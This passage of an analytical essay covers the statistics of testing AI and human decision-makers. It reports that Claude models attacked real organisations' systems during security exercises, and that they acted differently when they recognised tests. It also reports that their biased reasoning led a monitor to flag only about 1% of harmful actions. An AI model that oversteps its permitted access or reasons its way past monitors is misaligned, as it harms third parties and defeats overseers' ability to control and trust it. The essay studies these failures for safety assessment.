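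This is probably too pessimistic for most models, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it during the test, or act on it. In OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for harmful intentions, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% to 26.8% of cases. But there is some evidence that such awareness affects behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being in a test, and removing this reasoning could increase those actions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model's output included too many statements that it was in a test.

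More realistic tests help, but they cannot solve the problem for every danger. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI models. A well-informed model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the setting. There are also no real conversations to replay for those tasks.

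### When a model takes real systems for a test

A model can behave worse because it believes it is in a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

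Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other incident as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one record in 69 million. This ratio doesn't show that the failure rate is low, because nearly all the other records gave the models no opportunity to fail in this way. Similarly, most miles a Waymo drives contain no freeway closure for it to enter.

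The probability of failure on demand is more informative. Anthropic simulated a security exercise that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. To turn such figures into a failure rate in real use, one needs

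failure rate = share of uses in which the situation arises × chance of harmful action when it does

Anthropic does not know how often the situation arises. Suppose there are a billion uses a day and the model has a 31% chance of acting harmfully whenever the situation arises. If it arose in one in a million uses, there would be 310 harmful actions a day. If it arose in one in a billion, there would be about one every three days. The real figures would probably be lower, because Anthropic's test program was designed to provoke harmful actions, and models in ordinary use have safeguards that the tested models lacked.

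In the simulation, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody can tell from those runs what the models would have done if they had believed the surroundings were real. Testing them on real systems to find out would risk the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

What a model writes about its beliefs is not conclusive evidence either. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. By September, it had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the original record, changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real hardly changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that allowed it to continue.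 An automatic monitor that read this reasoning would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

A single good outcome can also mislead. Another model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped its attack once it identified the systems as real. When Anthropic reran the model from the same record, it continued the attack most of the time, so the first result may have been luck rather than good judgement.

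Nothing in Anthropic's checks before release had suggested misbehaviour this severe. The checks had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and showed signs of being both simulated and real, so no number of extra tests of the same kind would have found the problem. The checks also lacked statistical power. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training in respecting boundaries. The version without it scored slightly worse on the safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because its employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving out the extra training a mistake.

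A clean test result is more informative when the same test has exposed the failure in another model. Shortly before Anthropic's first report, OpenAI had disclosed a break-in by its own models, and Anthropic built a simplified simulation of that attack. None of the eight production models Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a model it had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The simulation can therefore detect at least some models that would attack, but a model that attacks only targets it classifies as real could still pass.

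### Statistics in a safety case

AI developers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, like Waymo's. Some researchers want to include formal statistical limits. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with an upper limit from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. In its standard form, with n independent tests and 95% confidence,

failure rate ≤ observed rate + √(3.0 / 2n)

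The paper acknowledges that such limits are very conservative and could force developers to abandon models that are safe enough. For rare failures, they are far looser than the rule of three. After a million clean tests, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 0.12%, about 400 times the limit from the rule of three. Reaching a limit of one in a billion would take 1.5 × 10¹⁸ clean tests instead of three billion. Both Hoeffding's inequality and the exact formula behind the rule of three assume that tests are independent, so there is no reason to use the looser limit when no failures have occurred.

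Combining many claims in one argument is harder. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and finds that the calculated confidence can fall towards zero even when the argument is realistic. Suppose a case depends on 20 claims and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the assessor should be only 36% sure that all of them hold. A more cautious method adds up the doubts without assuming independence. Twenty doubts of 5% add up to 100%, so it guarantees no confidence in the case. To be 99% sure of the whole case by this method, the assessor would need to be 99.95% sure of each claim.

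These calculations can be too pessimistic, because some claims support one another and a second safeguard may still work if the first fails. But a safety case that relies on tests depends at least on the claim that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. If an assessor is 95% sure of that claim and the case has no other safeguard, a billion more failure-free tests that the model can recognise as tests will not raise the assessor's confidence in the whole case above 95%.

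## Whether people and AI can be compared on equal terms

By the time anyone puts an AI model in charge of grave decisions, it will probably have gone through far more tests than the person it replaces. If a lack of evidence counts against the model, it seems that it should count against the person too. This parity argument has four steps:

1. To show from a record alone that a decision-maker's failure probability is at most p, one needs about 3/p representative decisions without a failure.
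2. For the gravest decisions, no individual person or AI model has such a record.
3. Testing therefore cannot show that either is trustworthy enough for those decisions.
4. Anyone who prefers one to the other must therefore rely on other evidence.

### How well the argument holds up

The figure of 3/p does not take prior knowledge into account. An assessor who is already fairly sure that a system is perfect needs far fewer tests, but that belief has to come from something other than the tests, so testing alone is still not enough. A proof might justify the belief for a short program, but nobody has anything similar for a head of government or a large language model.

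People and AI models can also be judged on evidence beyond their own records. A new surgeon can rely on the record of all surgeons with similar training, and a model can be tested on billions of simulated decisions. For the gravest decisions, though, the human record is short even if it includes everybody. The record of avoiding nuclear war, for example, covers only 81 years. Simulated decisions help only if they resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about test harnesses and oracles are especially serious here, because nobody knows how to simulate a government's worst crisis faithfully or which answers an automatic judge should accept.

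Even if neither candidate meets the required standard, one may come much closer than the other. Suppose the standard is one failure in a million decisions. A person has made 300 similar decisions without a failure, and a model has made 300,000 without one in a realistic simulation. The rule of three gives upper limits on the failure rate of one in 100 for the person and one in 100,000 for the model. The person's limit is 10,000 times the standard, and the model's is ten times. The third step is still correct, but it does not mean that the two are equally risky or that the evidence about them is equally weak.

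The last step has an exception, because testing can show which of two decision-makers is better without showing that either is good enough. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, partly by operating where a surgeon could not. Using the same test as for driverless cars, detecting an 80% reduction in failures takes 630 decisions if people fail once in 100, but 6.3 million if they fail once in a million. So the argument applies only to failures too rare to compare directly.

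It is reasonable for people to keep making these decisions until AI has proved itself, if the decisions are familiar ones that people have handled tolerably well. The case for this is weaker in a new situation, where the person has no relevant record either. Engineers who distrusted software sometimes heard similar advice, to build the system in hardware instead. Littlewood and Strigini replied that this usually does not solve the problem, because a hardware version of an equally complex system may be just as hard to validate.

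### Average accuracy and rare disasters

Doctors misdiagnose patients often enough for researchers to compare them directly with AI. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model simulates a panel of doctors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that existing medical AI typically receives all the findings at once. MAI-DxO instead has to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order.

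An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. The study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies only the findings requested, and makes up plausible results for tests not in the file. Another language model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

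In the 2026 results, MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the difficult cases. Physicians were right in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references and in 22% when they could not, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

With 304 cases, chance could easily shift the system's score by about four percentage points, far less than the 47-point gap. The physicians were generalists working alone, who might normally refer such patients to specialists, so the study doesn't compare the system with a hospital team. It does settle whether the system or the physicians do better on average at simulated cases like these, but smaller studies may not settle even that. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients* describes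 a test on the records of 76 emergency patients. The AI was right or close in 67% of cases and the better of two physicians in 55%, a gap of about nine patients that could plausibly be due to chance.

Microsoft's study cannot show how often MAI-DxO would make a disastrous error. The system was wrong in about 52 of the 304 cases. The 2025 grading scheme distinguishes diagnoses that are in the right general category but have the wrong cause from those likely to lead to harmful care, but the headline score counts both as wrong. Even if none of the 304 diagnoses had been dangerous, the rule of three would show only that the rate of dangerous diagnoses is below about 1%. If the system recommended a fatal treatment once in 10,000 cases, the study would have a 97% chance of including no examples. Nori and colleagues also had no healthy patients, so they could not measure how often the system finds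 a disease that is not there.

Even less is known about any one doctor's rare errors. The 21 doctors in the 2025 version completed an average of 36 cases each. A doctor who made no dangerous error in 36 cases could still have a dangerous-error rate as high as 8%.

For ordinary medicine, the average may be enough to decide which to use. In 10,000 cases like these, MAI-DxO would make about 4,700 more correct diagnoses than physicians with references. Even if it also made 100 more dangerous errors, the 1% limit, it would do more good than harm if more than one in 47 of those extra correct diagnoses prevented a similar harm. This assumes that the simulated results carry over to patients, which Microsoft has yet to test.

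The calculation works because a diagnostic error usually harms one patient. If each error killed a million people, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean an average of 100 deaths per decision, and better everyday decisions would be unlikely to make up for that. The rare errors that the study could not measure would matter more than average performance.

Some studies count dangerous errors directly. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared ward round records for 256 poisoning patients, written by senior physicians and by two AI models. Three emergency physicians graded the records without knowing who had written them. Records by one of the models, DeepSeek, had an average quality score of 24.14 out of 25, compared with 23.86 for the physicians' records. But eight of DeepSeek's records contained errors that could cause permanent harm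 or worse, compared with two of the physicians' records.

Zhu and colleagues report a significant difference in the number of dangerous records among the three groups, with a p-value of 0.02. The standard chi-square test on their published counts gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the difference could well be due to chance. If DeepSeek does produce four times as many dangerous records, a study would need roughly 550 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study illustrates well how an average can hide dangerous errors, but it is weak evidence that AI makes more of them.

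*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, reports evidence in the other direction. Clinicians scored 3.16 for avoiding serious harm, while every AI model scored above 4.25. But these scores are also averages, so a few terrible answers would hardly affect them.

A system can also score well on general measures of quality while making dangerous errors fairly often. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, found that 99% of the AI's responses agreed with local guidelines, but 2.5% raised major safety concerns. Including minor concerns, 115 responses contained potentially harmful advice. Clinicians seem to have followed this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so having them check it removed only some of the danger.

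*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured the harm AI models could cause when answering 100 real requests for specialist advice and 1,000 variations on them. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases involved an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

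Researchers can directly compare errors at these rates because they are common enough to count, but they cannot do the same for much rarer errors. *From risk classification to clinical action*, a study of AI advice on preventing diabetic foot ulcers, found no harmful recommendations but cautions that this does not rule out rare harm. It also excluded patients with active ulcers, who are among those bad advice could hurt most.

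### Decisions that happen only once

A government can make some decisions only once, such as giving someone authority that nobody can later take back. Because such a decision has no repeated trials, any estimate of its failure rate must come from a reference class of other cases, and the choice of class can determine the estimate.

Suppose a country is considering giving an AI system permanent command of its armed forces. The system has handled 30,000 simulated crises without giving a disastrous order. By the rule of three, its failure probability is below one in 10,000 per crisis. If there are four real crises a year, the chance of a disaster over the next century is at most about 4%.

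Now suppose historians find 20 cases in which a ruler gained lasting command of an army and nobody had the power to remove that ruler. If eight of those cases ended in disaster, the estimate for this transfer is 40%, ten times the limit from the simulations. (All these figures are invented.)

| Reference class | Imagined record | Estimated chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system's decisions in simulated crises | 0 disasters in 30,000 | at most 4% in a century |
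| Irrevocable transfers of military command to people | 8 disasters in 20 | 40% per transfer |
| Irrevocable transfers of military command to AI | no cases | none possible from the record |

The arithmetic is correct for both classes, and which one is more relevant depends on what causes the disasters. The simulations are useful evidence if the main danger is bad judgement in a single crisis, but nearly useless if the main danger is that nobody can correct a commander who goes wrong, because the testers could always stop or restart the system. The historical cases include this second danger, but many of those rulers may have caused disasters out of vanity or fear of losing power, and an AI system might not share those motives. The third class matches the decision best, but it contains no cases.

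A country that wanted to appoint a general as ruler for life would have the same problem, although the historical cases would be much more comparable. Those cases might count against the general.

The government could instead grant command for a year at a time. This would slowly produce a record, although 30 years without a disaster would rule out only risks above about 10% a year. More importantly, the government could withdraw command after the first signs of trouble. It can also refuse a permanent transfer now and agree to one later, but it cannot undo one. That is a strong reason to wait, whether the candidate is a person or an AI system, unless waiting is very dangerous.

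### Many decision-makers or one

A single AI model could replace thousands of people who now decide separately. Even if it makes mistakes no more often than they do, this can create a new danger, because all the decisions can go wrong at once. Suppose 1,000 bank managers must respond to the same financial panic, and each has a 1% chance of responding badly. If their errors are independent, about ten will respond badly. If one model with the same 1% chance of error gives every bank the same answer, the expected number of bad responses is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no bank will respond badly and a 1% chance that all of them will.

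This overstates the contrast between people and AI, because people's errors are not independent either. Managers read the same news and often have similar training, so some panics will be hard for nearly all of them, just as some inputs are hard for separately written programs. Suppose 2% of panics are hard, half of the managers get those wrong, and nobody gets the others wrong. Managers then get 1% of panics wrong on average, but in a hard panic half of them are wrong at the same time.

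| Who decides for the 1,000 banks | Expected bad responses | Chance of at least 100 | Chance of all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managers with independent errors | 10 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Managers who find the same panics hard | 10 | 2% | practically 0 |
| One AI model | 10 | 1% | 1% |

In this example, large groups of managers fail together more often than the model does, but only the model can make every bank fail at once. Whether the model is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If each bank's mistake hurts only its own customers, the average harm is the same in all three cases. If the economy can survive 500 failing banks but not 1,000, the model is far more dangerous.

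Shared decisions also provide less evidence than they seem to. A thousand copies of a model collect data on ordinary loans a thousand times as fast as one copy, but if they all go through the same financial panic, they provide data on only one panic. Estimating how often they will all fail together requires counting panics, and there may be only a few in a lifetime.

Replacing many people with one model can make second opinions less useful too. A second doctor may notice what the first missed, but a patient who asks the same model again may get the same wrong answer. Wu and colleagues found that doctors using the model GPT-5.4 often left out valuable recommendations it had made. If the doctors had included them, the combined answers would have been better than either the doctors' or the model's. This is a reason to combine people and AI rather than choose between them, in a design where no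 single part needs to be ultra-reliable.

When many copies of one model share a fault, the developer can correct them all at once, whereas retraining thousands of people may take years. For frequent, limited errors, this advantage could outweigh the loss of variety. It does not help with an irreversible error that every copy makes on the same day.

### Reasons for trust beyond testing

People who prefer human decision-makers can argue that humans share much of their psychology, which makes another person's behaviour easier to predict. They can also argue that people are accountable, since someone who decides badly may lose a job or go to prison. One advantage of AI is that testers can repeat the same test on a model many times and change one detail at a time. Researchers can also inspect and alter a model's internal activity in much more detail than a human brain's.

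Wu and colleagues' study shows the value of repeatable tests. The researchers gave the AI models 1,100 tasks but each doctor only six. When they changed details that should not have affected the advice, every model did worse. Six cases would be far too few to reveal such a weakness in an individual doctor. But the 1,100 tasks were based on 100 cases, so they provide less evidence than 1,100 unrelated cases would.

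Nobody can yet determine how often a model will fail at grave decisions by inspecting it, but human minds are hardly better understood. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a suggestion to think of a human as "a really badly designed AI" that nobody understands. Shared psychology helps people predict one another in familiar situations, but it may also lead many people to make the same mistake in new situations, where Wei Dai thinks human values might fail.

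Accountability gives people a reason to be careful, but it does not prevent honest mistakes, and it ends when nobody can remove the person in charge. *Human safety problem* compares the problem of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals to the principal-agent problem, in which people who act for others serve their own interests instead. An ambitious official may behave well until nobody can dismiss them, much as an AI model may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. Good behaviour under supervision is therefore weak evidence of what either would do with power that nobody could take back.
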